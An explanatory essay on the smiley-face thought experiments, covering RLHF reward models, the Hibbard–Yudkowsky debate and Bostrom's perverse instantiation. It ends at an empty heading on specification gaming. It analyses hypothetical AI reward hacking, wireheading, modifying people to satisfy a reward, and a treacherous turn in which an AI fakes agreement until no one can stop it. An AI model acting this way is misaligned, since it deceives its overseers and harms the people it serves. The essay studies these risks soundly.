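# Smiley-face thought experiments and learned reward models

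## What a learned reward model is and what the dispute is about

The smiley-face thought experiments are two short stories about a very capable AI whose makers want it to produce human smiles. In the tiling case, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces because they count as smiles by its measure. In the face-paralysis case, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the AI paralyses people's facial muscles so that everybody beams permanently. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, sets the two side by side and gives them slightly different goals: "maximize smiles" for the tiling AI and "make us smile" for the paralysing one. A better smile detector might prevent the tiling case, since a tiny smiley face is not a human smile, but it would still accept a paralysed face, which really is a smiling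 human face.

Both stories are older than the chatbots that people now cite as evidence against them. Since 2022, AI companies have trained language models on human approval using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the results have mostly been polite assistants. People disagree about whether this shows that the stories cannot happen, that they concern another kind of machine, or only that they have not happened yet.

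Each of those answers is a claim about the stories' premises. Two of these premises are that the machine has learned something other than what its makers meant by a smile, and that it acts in the world to get as much of that thing as it can. *Refuting* the stories means showing that a premise is false. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, whose 2001 proposal set off the argument, tried this in a reply that Yudkowsky reprinted in *Magical Categories*. Hibbard wrote that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, it will recognise human expressions better than we do, and tiny pictures will not fool it. *Sidestepping* the stories means building systems for which a premise does not hold, even if it would hold for some other machine. A program that only answers questions, and is scored as soon as it finishes an answer, may be such a system. *Postponing* them means holding the failure off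 only at present levels of optimisation and capability. Hibbard's *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) quotes and answers an email in which Yudkowsky was already predicting this. Yudkowsky wrote that a machine rewarded for happy faces "will appear to work" for as long as it lacks the physical means to replace people with little mannequins.

That prediction makes it hard to settle the dispute by pointing to well-behaved chatbots, because we would expect good behaviour so far under any of the three verdicts. Telling the verdicts apart requires looking at how the training works and where it stops working.

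### Reward and policy

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and the training process gives its behaviour a numerical score, called the *reward*. An algorithm then adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. The *policy* is the system considered as a rule for choosing what to do in each situation.

Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026), a textbook by a researcher who has trained many such models, introduces the idea with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is close to random, and the heater turns on and off regardless of the temperature. After many rounds the policy settles into a sensible rule, such as "on below 70, off otherwise". The thermostat can learn this without wanting its reward or representing it at all.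 The reward is part of the training process, and whether a more capable system would come to pursue it is a separate question.

An engineer can write the thermostat's reward in one line, but nobody knows how to do that for a good reply to someone panicking about tomorrow's presentation, another of Lambert's examples. RLHF instead learns the reward from people's choices. Engineers train a neural network, called a *reward model*, on human judgements until it can predict how people would score an output.

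### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI started with GPT-3, a network that had learned to continue text from the internet. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model answered questions, whereas the original would often have just continued the text.

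For each prompt, a contractor then ranked between four and nine sampled replies from best to worst. A single ranking could contain as many as 36 pairs, and the whole set covered 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so on roughly one pair in four, two careful people would have given the reward model opposite labels to learn from.

To build the reward model, OpenAI took a copy of a language model and replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The number gets its meaning from a formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model:

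$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are two replies to it, *r* is the score the reward model gives a reply, and *P* is the predicted probability that a person would pick *y*₁. If the scores are equal, *P* is 50%. If *y*₁ scores 1 point higher than *y*₂, *P* is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, *P* is 88%.

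Fitting the model adjusts the network so that it gives higher probability to the choices people made in the pairs. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the human choice. If the two scores differ by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the contractor picked the higher-scoring reply and 1.31 when the contractor picked the other one. The correction is also larger in the second case.

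Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score would change no prediction. OpenAI set the zero point so that the contractors' demonstration answers averaged zero. A high score therefore means that people would probably choose the reply over the alternatives, not that the reply is good by some absolute standard or will benefit the user later.

The contractors compared only the kinds of replies that the models of the day happened to produce. The reward model will still score text unlike any of those replies, but no human choice supports that score. Such text is *off-distribution*, meaning unlike the examples on which a model was trained. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, that superficial features that tend to accompany quality, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, can come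 to dominate the scores of off-distribution text. The tiny smiley face in the tiling case is also off-distribution, at least if nobody thought to include one when training the smile detector.

### Training the policy against the score

Reinforcement learning can begin once the reward model is trained. The training program draws a prompt, the policy produces a reply, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm, which for InstructGPT was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the policy towards replies that score higher. Each episode consists of a single prompt and reply. OpenAI used another 31,000 prompts for this stage, and the reward model rated the replies in place of contractors.

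If the score were the whole objective, training would push the policy towards whatever text the reward model rates highest, including text of a kind that no contractor ever saw. Past some point this makes the replies worse while the score still climbs, which is known as overoptimisation. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

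Here π is the policy being trained and *D* is the collection of prompts. The first term is the average score over prompts *x* from *D* and the policy's replies *y*. The penalty is also averaged over the prompts, and β sets its weight. The reference policy, π_ref, is usually the imitation-trained model from which the run began.

*D*_KL is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the policy it started as, called the reference. We can estimate it by sampling many replies from the trained policy, dividing each reply's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference, taking the logarithm, and averaging the results. The divergence is zero if the two policies behave identically and grows large if the trained policy often produces replies that the reference would hardly ever produce.

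The penalty is partly meant to keep the language natural. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives another reason, which bears more directly on the thought experiments. The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the samples the reward model was trained on, where its scores still have some human evidence behind them.

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a β of 0.05 in its experiments and lowered it to 0.0325 for its larger reward models, which benefited from a weaker penalty. Lambert derives the policy that would solve the objective exactly. It multiplies the reference policy's probability for each reply by *e* raised to the power *r*/β, where *r* is the reply's score, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With β at 0.05, a one-point lead in score multiplies a reply's odds against its rival by *e*²⁰,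 or about 485 million. That factor is large, but any particular long reply has a minute probability to begin with. Spread over 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), the same factor makes each token only about 10% more likely.

A high enough score can outweigh the penalty. A reply to which the reference policy gave zero probability would stay impossible, but language models give almost every string of text some small probability. The penalty therefore doesn't show that either side of the dispute is wrong. It makes strange cases harder to reach without making the reward model right about them. Someone who thinks RLHF sidesteps the thought experiments can fairly count the penalty as part of the design, but someone who thinks it postpones them will point out that developers can turn β down.

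### What stays fixed and what changes

During a training run, the reward model and the reference policy stay fixed, while the policy and a helper network that estimates expected reward are updated. The reward model scores new replies from the current policy, so as the run goes on, these replies may become less like the ones the reward model was trained on.

Between training runs, developers can collect new comparisons of replies from the latest policy, fit a new reward model to them, and train a new policy against that model. OpenAI said these steps could be repeated indefinitely, although most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT came from imitation-trained models and only some from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

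Hibbard's 2001 proposal was to train a recogniser of happiness and then hard-wire it into a more intelligent machine. RLHF with fresh comparisons improves on this because people who see a policy exploiting the reward model can mark the trick down in the next round. This correction works only if the trick appears in the sampled replies, the contractors notice it, and there is a next round. Those conditions are easily met when a chatbot pads its answers, but not when an AI has just paralysed everyone's face.

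### What laboratories train on now

Human comparisons are now one of several inputs to training. Leading developers do not publish their full methods, but OpenAI gave an unusually frank account after it withdrew an excessively flattering version of its GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains a model on ideal responses from humans or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The relative weights of the signals shape the result. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI post on the same episode, describes starting from the principles in the Model Spec and using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help teach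 the model how to apply them.

AI systems also do much of the judging. In AI feedback, a language model compares the replies instead of a contractor. Developers may give this model a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a particular prompt, and have it mark the reply against each one. Lambert reports that academic work finds AI-generated preference data about as good as human data, but that the frontier laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Some developers drop the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the preferred and rejected replies, a method called direct preference optimisation. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use automatic checks, which reward an answer that matches the known one or a program that passes its tests. In the last stage of training its R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek used automatic checks for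 reasoning problems and preference-based reward models for general use.

Wang and colleagues regard these as variations on a single arrangement, in which an evaluator scores an output and the score stands in for what the developers wanted. An AI judge passes on its own blind spots, and a check on the final answer doesn't assess how the system reached it. This is a good reason to think the newer methods don't escape the dispute, but they aren't interchangeable. Flattery can raise a score from a contractor or an AI judge but not from a unit test, though a program can pass a unit test without doing the job.

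## Hibbard and Yudkowsky on rewarding a machine for human smiles

Bill Hibbard, who worked on scientific visualisation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, first published his idea in a column for people in computer graphics. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) expected machines far more intelligent than people within about a century. They would talk with billions of us at once, and we would understand their minds about as well as our pets understand ours. He wanted to decide in advance what such machines would value.

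Hibbard wanted to protect people through a machine's values rather than through rules, since a learning machine needs values to reinforce its behaviour anyway. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human being, are ambiguous like all laws, and Hibbard worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed that engineers first build relatively simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when people are unhappy. The machines could also learn to predict future happiness and use those predictions as values too.

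The column never mentions smiles. Yudkowsky later shortened Hibbard's faces, voices and body language to the smile, a version that is easier to mock. Hibbard also saw some ways the plan could go wrong. He warned that if engineers reduced a machine's values to a single number, such as average human happiness, they might reinforce behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. He also thought that a machine that desired human company might force itself on us, so he suggested rewarding it only if people want to be with it. He expected such a machine to try to attract our company, but he didn't mention, and may not have considered, that it might do this by making people crave it.

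### The mannequins of 2003

Hibbard and Yudkowsky began arguing in May 2003 on the SL4 mailing list, after Hibbard criticised the safety guidelines of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky was a researcher. Hibbard thought the main danger was political. He expected corporations to build machines that value profit and governments to build machines that value power, and he thought only regulation backed by a strong public movement could stop them. Yudkowsky replied on 10 May that few people want to destroy the world, and that he was more afraid of somebody getting the definitions wrong. He wrote that people who fought over what to tell an AI would be wasting their time, because the AI "would not hear what they thought they had said".

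Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation that would help. On 29 May, Hibbard proposed that any learning machine above a certain computing power, perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second, be required to have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value. Experts in human behaviour would train an algorithm to produce that value by recognising happiness in faces, voices and body language.

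Yudkowsky replied the same day that a drug he called euphoride would satisfy this definition, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The mannequins would produce a reward only if the recogniser misclassified them as people, whereas the drug would produce one even if the recogniser classified every face correctly, because the people who took it really would look and sound happy. Most of the later argument was about the mannequins and their successors, the smiley faces, but the error that Hibbard eventually admitted was much closer to the problem with the drug.

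Yudkowsky expected the machine to behave well at first partly because it would be physically weak. It might also calculate that it "cannot win such a battle once begun" and behave well while it waited.

Hibbard replied the next morning that Yudkowsky was describing something without intelligence, a tight loop that responds to a stimulus and takes the nearest reward. An intelligent machine has to work out which of its earlier actions led to a later reward, known as the credit assignment problem, and for that it needs a model of the world. In a good model, Hibbard thought, human happiness goes with a loving family, food, shelter, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. The machine would use that model to promote people's long-term happiness.

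Earlier in the month, Hibbard had sketched how a simple reward could grow into something better. He wrote that a baby loves its mother because of warmth, milk, touch, smiles and sounds, and that as the baby learns, these simple values become connected to a rich set of values about the mother herself. He used himself as an adult example. The sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but his model of the world never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

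This may well be right about babies and husbands, but a model of the world predicts what an action will lead to. If a tape recording would produce the rewarded sound, an accurate model will predict that. Hibbard left the tape recorder alone because he cared about his wife and not only about the sound. He needed a reason to expect a machine to develop the same way, but he only asserted that any truly intelligent machine would.

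Hibbard's counterattack was better. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument works against any definition of values concrete enough for a machine to use. The Institute's guidelines escaped it only by leaving their value words undefined, which anyone with bad motives could exploit. Yudkowsky had more or less admitted this on 10 May, when he called his own theory "confessedly incomplete" and said that a working version would have to be defined entirely in terms of things in the physical world, information from the machine's senses, and computations the machine knows how to perform. He didn't yet have a definition that could be proved wrong, as Hibbard did.

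### Too stupid to rule a galaxy?

In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom was editing. In it he quoted the 2001 proposal, told a story about an army neural network that failed to detect tanks, and asked whether a machine built to Hibbard's plan would tile the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard objected that he had never proposed to use the army's kind of network and had since replaced his 2001 proposal with a better one, and that Yudkowsky was assuming a poor implementation.

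Hibbard's public response, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), accuses Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by describing a machine intelligent enough to take control of a galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. Hibbard wrote that even simple neural networks can learn the difference, and he cited face recognition systems that were already picking out individuals in surveillance video. In an email of 7 June, he asked Yudkowsky whether he thought reinforcement learning must fail at intelligence, or could succeed at intelligence and still fail at friendliness. If Yudkowsky meant the second, Hibbard wanted him to show it for a machine that recognises people properly.

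Yudkowsky thought that Hibbard was picturing an AI that reads its instructions, sees that they are silly, and rejects them. He told Hibbard on 6 June that no such reader exists, because "The AI *is* the code." He argued that people call something stupid when it is far from their own goals, and that a machine with a different goal has no reason to find it stupid.

Hibbard's 2001 design also removes most of the contradiction. In it, relatively simple machines learn to recognise happiness, and more intelligent machines inherit the result. The later machine could have complete information about smileys and still get its reward from the crude recogniser wired in years before. Hibbard's promise of a better-than-human recogniser changes the order of construction, and it would be a real improvement. But accuracy has to mean agreement with people on cases they have judged, and those cases did not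 yet include molecular smiley faces.

### The tanks and the missing label

Yudkowsky told the tank story in full two years later, in *Magical Categories*. Army researchers had 200 photographs, half showing camouflaged tanks among trees and half showing only trees. They trained a neural network on 100 of the photographs, and it classified all of the other 100 correctly. The Pentagon then ran its own tests, and the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

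Yudkowsky said that he had seen the tank story in several versions and had never tracked down a source, and he called it a parable that "might or might not be fact". We can't count it as evidence about neural networks, but it does illustrate how a careful test can fail. The 100 test photographs had the same accidental link between tanks and clouds as the training photographs, so no score on them could have exposed the mistake. Past success gives a statistical guarantee about new cases only if they come from the same process as the old ones.

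Yudkowsky had also reversed the story in an email to Hibbard on 12 June 2006. If the researchers had wanted a weather detector, they could have used the same photographs with the same labels, and a slightly different learning algorithm might have given them a network that detected tanks instead. More computing power wouldn't prevent either mistake, even in a network the size of a planet, because the photographs contain no information about which of the two rules the researchers had in mind.

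To show how much the examples leave open, *Magical Categories* counts the possibilities. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. If a concept is a rule that marks every possible image "yes" or "no", the number of concepts is

$$2^{\left(2^{65536}\right)}$$

Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining concepts. Of those left, half always give "yes" and half "no" for any unlabelled image, so a learner with no preference among them would need to see every possible image. Any learner that does better must have an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to settle on some concepts rather than others.

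The count can't show that a machine will learn the wrong concept, because it applies equally to every classifier that works well on new photographs and to every child who learns what a dog is from a few dogs. It shows only that the outcome depends entirely on the learner's bias, and we have to study trained networks to find out whether theirs is suitable.

Yudkowsky's smaller example is easier to picture. A machine trains on three smiles, which its makers label "yes", and eight other images, which they label "no". It grows into a superintelligence and meets eleven new images, among them two molecular smiley faces. Here are two concepts that it might have learned:

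| Images | Label in training | Concept A: a smiling human | Concept B: anything shaped like a smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three smiles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car | No | No | No |
| A new smile | None | Yes | Yes |
| Two new frowns, two new cats, two galaxies and two nanofactories (molecular-scale factories) | None | No | No |
| Two molecular smiley faces | None | No | Yes |

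The two concepts agree on all eleven training images and on nine of the eleven new ones. The makers want concept A, but their labels fit B equally well.

Hibbard had written that his machine would make "discriminations that are trivial to current humans". Yudkowsky agreed but said that this was beside the point. A program can *discriminate* between two images, or notice that they differ, by comparing their pixels. It needs information from outside the images to *classify* them, which means deciding which ones count as smiles. A superintelligence could tell a person's smile from a speck of matter shaped like one and still count both as smiles. Similarly, someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though they know she is made of paint.

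The distinction led the two men to agree on one point of wording. Hibbard had asked Yudkowsky to consider a machine that recognises people and their emotions "as accurately as any human". Yudkowsky suggested "classify in the same way humans do" instead, and on 15 June Hibbard accepted this as better.

### Would the machine learn what people agree on?

Hibbard did not think the new wording weakened his argument. He wrote in the same email that people constantly rely on agreement about categories and couldn't understand one another without it. They disagree about some borderline cases, so no machine could match every person, but an intelligent machine could learn to agree with them where they agree with one another. The consensus that a tiny molecular smiley face isn't a human being is about as clear as any. Hibbard also believed that human brains are reinforcement learners. If so, reinforcement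 learning has already produced billions of minds that share these categories, and Yudkowsky needed to explain why it couldn't produce another.

Yudkowsky had complained that Hibbard could always escape criticism by appealing to some unspecified better algorithm. Hibbard replied that he was entitled to, because reinforcement learning is a problem that many algorithms can solve, and he had never claimed that a network like the army's was enough for intelligence. His reply was fair, but it left him defending a machine whose inductive bias nobody could inspect, because nobody knew what the algorithm was.

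Anyone can repair the example in the table by adding a few smiley faces to the training set with the label "no". *Magical Categories* replies that makers can only label what they have thought of, and that they haven't thought of most of the strange things a superintelligence could build. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a tiny artificial agent with a happiness counter set to a googolplex, an enormous number. Another is Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose life support was the subject of a bitter public dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was still breathing on life support with such severe brain damage, and so the question had never affected how people sorted the living from the dead.

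These examples illustrate different problems. People disagreed about Schiavo, so Hibbard's consensus would not help with a case like hers. There is no such disagreement about molecular smiley faces, which makes them a surprisingly poor illustration of the idea that new cases raise new moral questions. They illustrate the narrower point that everyone can agree on a boundary without having put enough information into the labels to convey it.

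Yudkowsky thought that two habits of mind kept Hibbard from seeing the gap. We underestimate how complicated the concepts we form around things we value are, because we don't notice our values shaping them. We also assume that a clever machine would reject a repugnant classification, because we would never choose it ourselves. He called the result a magical category, a simple word like "good" or "smile" that the designer expects to specify everything the AI should do.

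### Learning that never stops

By the time of the 2006 emails, Hibbard had given up on hard-wiring a recogniser of human happiness. In a 2004 conference paper, which he quoted in his first email, he proposed two sets of learning processes running together. One learns to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognises. The other learns how to behave, reinforced by human happiness as the first recognises it. Hibbard thought continued learning would be safer because the world will keep changing, especially once intelligent machines are changing it. He wasn't sure that a hard-wired recogniser would inevitably turn out badly, but he told Yudkowsky he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper.

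The revision answers much of Yudkowsky's argument. In his email of 6 June, Yudkowsky had argued that a young machine can't fill the galaxy with smiley faces, so it is never taught that doing so doesn't count. If learning continues, people can correct the machine when the situation arises, much as developers can now update a reward model with new comparisons.

Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he saw "no relevant difference" between the two proposals. The machine would also have to learn the concept of human agreement from examples, and it might count tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. In *Magical Categories*, he describes a machine that manufactures a horde of things that fit its concept of a programmer saying "Yes, that's happiness!" and has them say it about hydrogen atoms. This trains the recogniser to classify hydrogen atoms as happiness. The machine then gets its reward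 by making hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

Hibbard could reply that everyone knows a loudspeaker isn't a person, so loudspeakers would have no influence. But in his design, the machine learns who counts as human with the help of those it already counts. If it starts with the right people and changes slowly, they can stop it from counting loudspeakers as human. If it counts a few anyway, their output will influence whether it counts more. Yudkowsky expected any correction to come too late anyway, because by the time a superintelligence was making smiley faces, their number would outweigh its makers' "frantic frowns".

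"No relevant difference" is still too strong. Unlike a hard-wired machine, a machine that keeps learning can unlearn any mistaken concept that becomes apparent while people are still able to object. Only mistakes that stay hidden until the machine is powerful enough to ignore objections would remain. Yudkowsky gave reasons to think such mistakes are possible, but he didn't show that there would be many, or that a learner under constant correction would be likely to make one.

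### When the machine knows exactly what a smile is

On 7 June Hibbard had listed six things that a fair example should grant him:

1. The machine recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and keeps relearning this as people change.
2. It gives the dead the lowest possible happiness score, so that it gains nothing by killing the miserable.
3. It combines people's happiness by averaging or some similar method, so that it gains nothing simply by changing how many people there are.
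4. It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, so that it concentrates on those who need help.
5. It learns what produces long-term happiness in each person.
6. It learns how people affect one another's happiness.

Yudkowsky replied to Hibbard that this was "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" and did not go through the list, though it could have helped his argument. A machine could satisfy all six conditions by operating on everyone's brain to make them permanently content. It would recognise people correctly, kill no one, treat the unhappiest first, and have an excellent model of what makes each person happy.

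Yudkowsky made a cruder version of the point at the end of *Magical Categories*. Suppose Hibbard managed to give an AI a concept that covers every expression he would call a smile and nothing else. While the AI was weak, it could only get smiles by pleasing its programmers, so it would appear to work. Once it had its own nanotechnology, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing". Better labels would not prevent this outcome or Bostrom's similar but milder case of paralysed faces.

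One reader of the post added that the AI would behave well early on mainly to trick its programmers into letting it develop further. If its reward grows with the number of smiles, the few it can win by pleasing the programmers are trivial compared with the number it could get by copying faces.

Another early commenter, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, agreed that happy faces were too shallow a goal but had some sympathy with Hibbard. He argued that intelligence requires reliable abstractions, so a superintelligent machine might fill the world with happy faces if that were its goal, but not because it had mistaken smiling faces for happy people. "It's not that stupid," he wrote. Yudkowsky replied that this counted against Hibbard's plan, because a machine that knows the difference, and whose reward depends on smiling faces, will keep concentrating on the faces.

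Hibbard could fairly say that he had asked for happiness, with voices and body language as further signs of it, and that nobody with a wired-up face is happy. This answers the wired-face example but not euphoride, which Yudkowsky had mentioned in 2003. Another reader of the post, who thought the smiley faces "one of the stupidest possible examples", suggested that Yudkowsky should have used an AI that puts a contentment drug in the water supply. Yudkowsky had started with a very similar example, but the mannequins then became his main one.

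### What Hibbard conceded and what stayed open

In 2012 Hibbard published a short correction, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. He had by then replaced expressions of happiness with a better target, "long-term life satisfaction", but he wrote that the AI would still "maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans" to make them easier to satisfy. He credited the general problem to the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey. He still thought the smiley-face claim was mistaken, but he called it moot now that he had admitted the "true error".

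Yudkowsky's question about unlabelled cases isn't quite moot, because Hibbard's next design also depends on a learned concept. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) proposed that a machine should score possible futures by people's present values, so that it would gain nothing by changing those values. It would use a learned model of each person to rate the futures. Many of those futures would be unlike anything the model had observed people judge, so Yudkowsky's question applies to them too. Hibbard's appeal in 2006 to what people agree on had not explained why a learner would acquire their concept rather than a similar one that fits the same examples.

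Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he didn't consider reinforcement learning adequate for intelligence. Hibbard replied that in that case its friendliness didn't matter, because a system that isn't intelligent isn't a threat. Yudkowsky had already said he needed to move on, and the emails Hibbard collected end with that reply. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky called the problem of unfamiliar cases "unpatchable" though not unsolvable, and said the deeper solutions were beyond the scope of the post. He expected a machine to miss the boundary people want because that boundary depends on human values, which the machine wouldn't share. But he had no trained system to test this on, and his two columns of smiles fit the training labels equally well.

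## Bostrom's perverse instantiation and the premises behind it

In Bostrom's face-paralysis case, published six years after *Magical Categories*, the AI need not misunderstand what a smile is. Bostrom called this kind of failure *perverse instantiation*. Wolf-Brenner quotes his definition in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*: an AI discovers a way to satisfy "the criteria of its final goal that violates the intentions of the programmers" who set the goal. A *final goal* is one that the AI pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else.

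Chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* lists perverse instantiation among the "malignant" failures. *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group guide to the chapter, points out that people don't get a second try after such a failure, and that it can happen only if the builders have first succeeded in making an unprecedentedly competent agent. In many other failures, the AI doesn't do much.

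### Repairing the goal

In Bostrom's example, an AI given the goal "make us smile" paralyses our facial muscles into a smile. Most people who hear that goal think of jokes. John Danaher, in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, attributes this to biases and filters that stop odd methods from occurring to us. An AI without those filters might treat jokes as a laborious way to get smiles.

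The obvious fix is to rule out that method by changing the goal to "make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles". The AI then stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles, which produces the same smiles.

Bostrom thinks it unpromising to define a goal by people's expressions of satisfaction or approval, so he next supposes that the programmers somehow give the AI the goal "make us happy". The AI implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. It might satisfy this goal even better by copying our minds onto computers, recording a minute of digital ecstasy and replaying it forever, provided that the copies counted as "us".

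The ban on interfering with facial muscles fails because it leaves other unacceptable methods that produce more smiling than acceptable ones. Suppose that paralysis produces 100 units of smiling, brain stimulation 99 and good jokes 10 (the numbers are invented). If the programmers ban paralysis, the AI switches to brain stimulation. To get jokes, they would have to ban every unacceptable method that scores above 10, including the ones they haven't thought of. Asking for happiness instead changes which methods score well, but it leaves out other things people care about, such as having a life beyond the feeling of happiness.

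One reader of Grace's guide pointed to a more general version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If an objective depends on only some of the variables that describe the world, optimising it will often push the others to extreme values, and we may care a great deal about one of those. For example, "make us smile" depends on the position of our mouths but not on whether we can still eat.

Bostrom offers his three goals only as illustrations, and because they were chosen for failing, they can't show that every goal fails. Another of Grace's readers proposed a goal meant to be safe: make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or in any way preventing the world from "going on as usual". Any perverse way of doing this would violate the last clause. The reader added that if an AI can't understand that clause, we have no reason to think it can understand "make 10 paperclips".

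This fix is better than Bostrom's because it covers methods nobody has listed. But the two halves of the instruction aren't equally hard. Making paperclips always changes the world a little, and specifying which changes matter depends far more on what people value than counting to ten does.

Another possible repair is a richer measure of well-being. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) considers PERMA, a psychological model that combines positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Paralysed people would score badly on most of those. But the paper warns that a goal informed by psychology could also have perverse instantiations.

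### "This is not what we meant"

Bostrom expects readers to object that a superintelligent AI would know what its programmers meant. He agrees that it may, but its final goal is to make us happy, not to do what they meant, so knowing their intentions is useful to it only for achieving that goal. It might study their intentions so that it can fake agreement until it has a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that nobody can stop it.

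In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being charming and making money. It gets better at these as it gets smarter, until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal more reliably. If it is still too weak to get away with this, it may hide the idea and wait. Bostrom calls the eventual change in behaviour a *treacherous turn*. The AI need not have planned this from the start, because it may think of the electrodes only once it is smarter.

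The answer assumes that the programmers fix the goal before the AI understands what they want. This was a natural assumption when people expected to write goals in code. Bostrom (2014) notes in *Superintelligence* that computer languages have no built-in term for "happiness", so a definition would have to end in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. If a good concept of happiness were available before the goal was fixed, programmers might be able to use it to set the goal, though a machine can have a concept of happiness without having happiness as a goal. Some readers doubted even in 2014 that the task was so hard. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014) counts Bostrom's view that ethical behaviour is especially difficult to implement among the flaws in his analysis.

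### Fake smiles, forced smiles and no smiles

Writers often treat three different failures as one. In the tiling case, the wrong things count as smiles. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes a version in which an AI fills the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiling humans. In the face-paralysis case, the smiles are real, but the AI produces them in a way nobody wanted. In *wireheading*, the system seizes the mechanism that delivers its reward and sets the reward to its maximum without needing to produce any smiles.

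*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper, gives an example that could fit either of two categories. An AI told to make children smile sews permanent smiles onto newborns. This belongs with face paralysis if a stitched mouth counts as a smile, and with tiling otherwise.

The electrodes in Bostrom's "make us happy" example are closer to face paralysis than to wireheading, though they resemble the latter. They go into human heads, people really do feel pleasure, and the AI's own measure of success works as its makers built it. Hibbard used "wireheading" more broadly in 2014. He had admitted that his 2001 proposal mistakenly gave an AI a reason to modify people, and he called this error another form of wireheading. He illustrated it with an AI that performs brain surgery on the person who rewards it. When a person's reactions are the source of the reward, operating on that person is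 much the same as seizing the reward signal.

Petersen describes a case between tiling and wireheading. An AI rewarded when a camera shows a big pile of paperclips may learn to stare at photographs of paperclips, which feeds its reward mechanism a false input without altering the mechanism. Petersen suggests that several kinds of evidence at once would be harder to fake, and compares this to how evolution steered us towards reproduction through separate rewards for eating, mating and so on. He admits that this is less likely to help against a system that can rewrite its own reward pathway.

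*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) retells the tiling case with an AI that notices that happy people tend to smile, adopts the number of smiling faces as its measure of success, and fills the universe with smileys. Here the AI itself wrongly substitutes smiles for happiness. This is harder to believe than Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's version, because an AI that already aimed at happiness would have a reason to notice when smiles no longer indicated it.

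### Specification gaming, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

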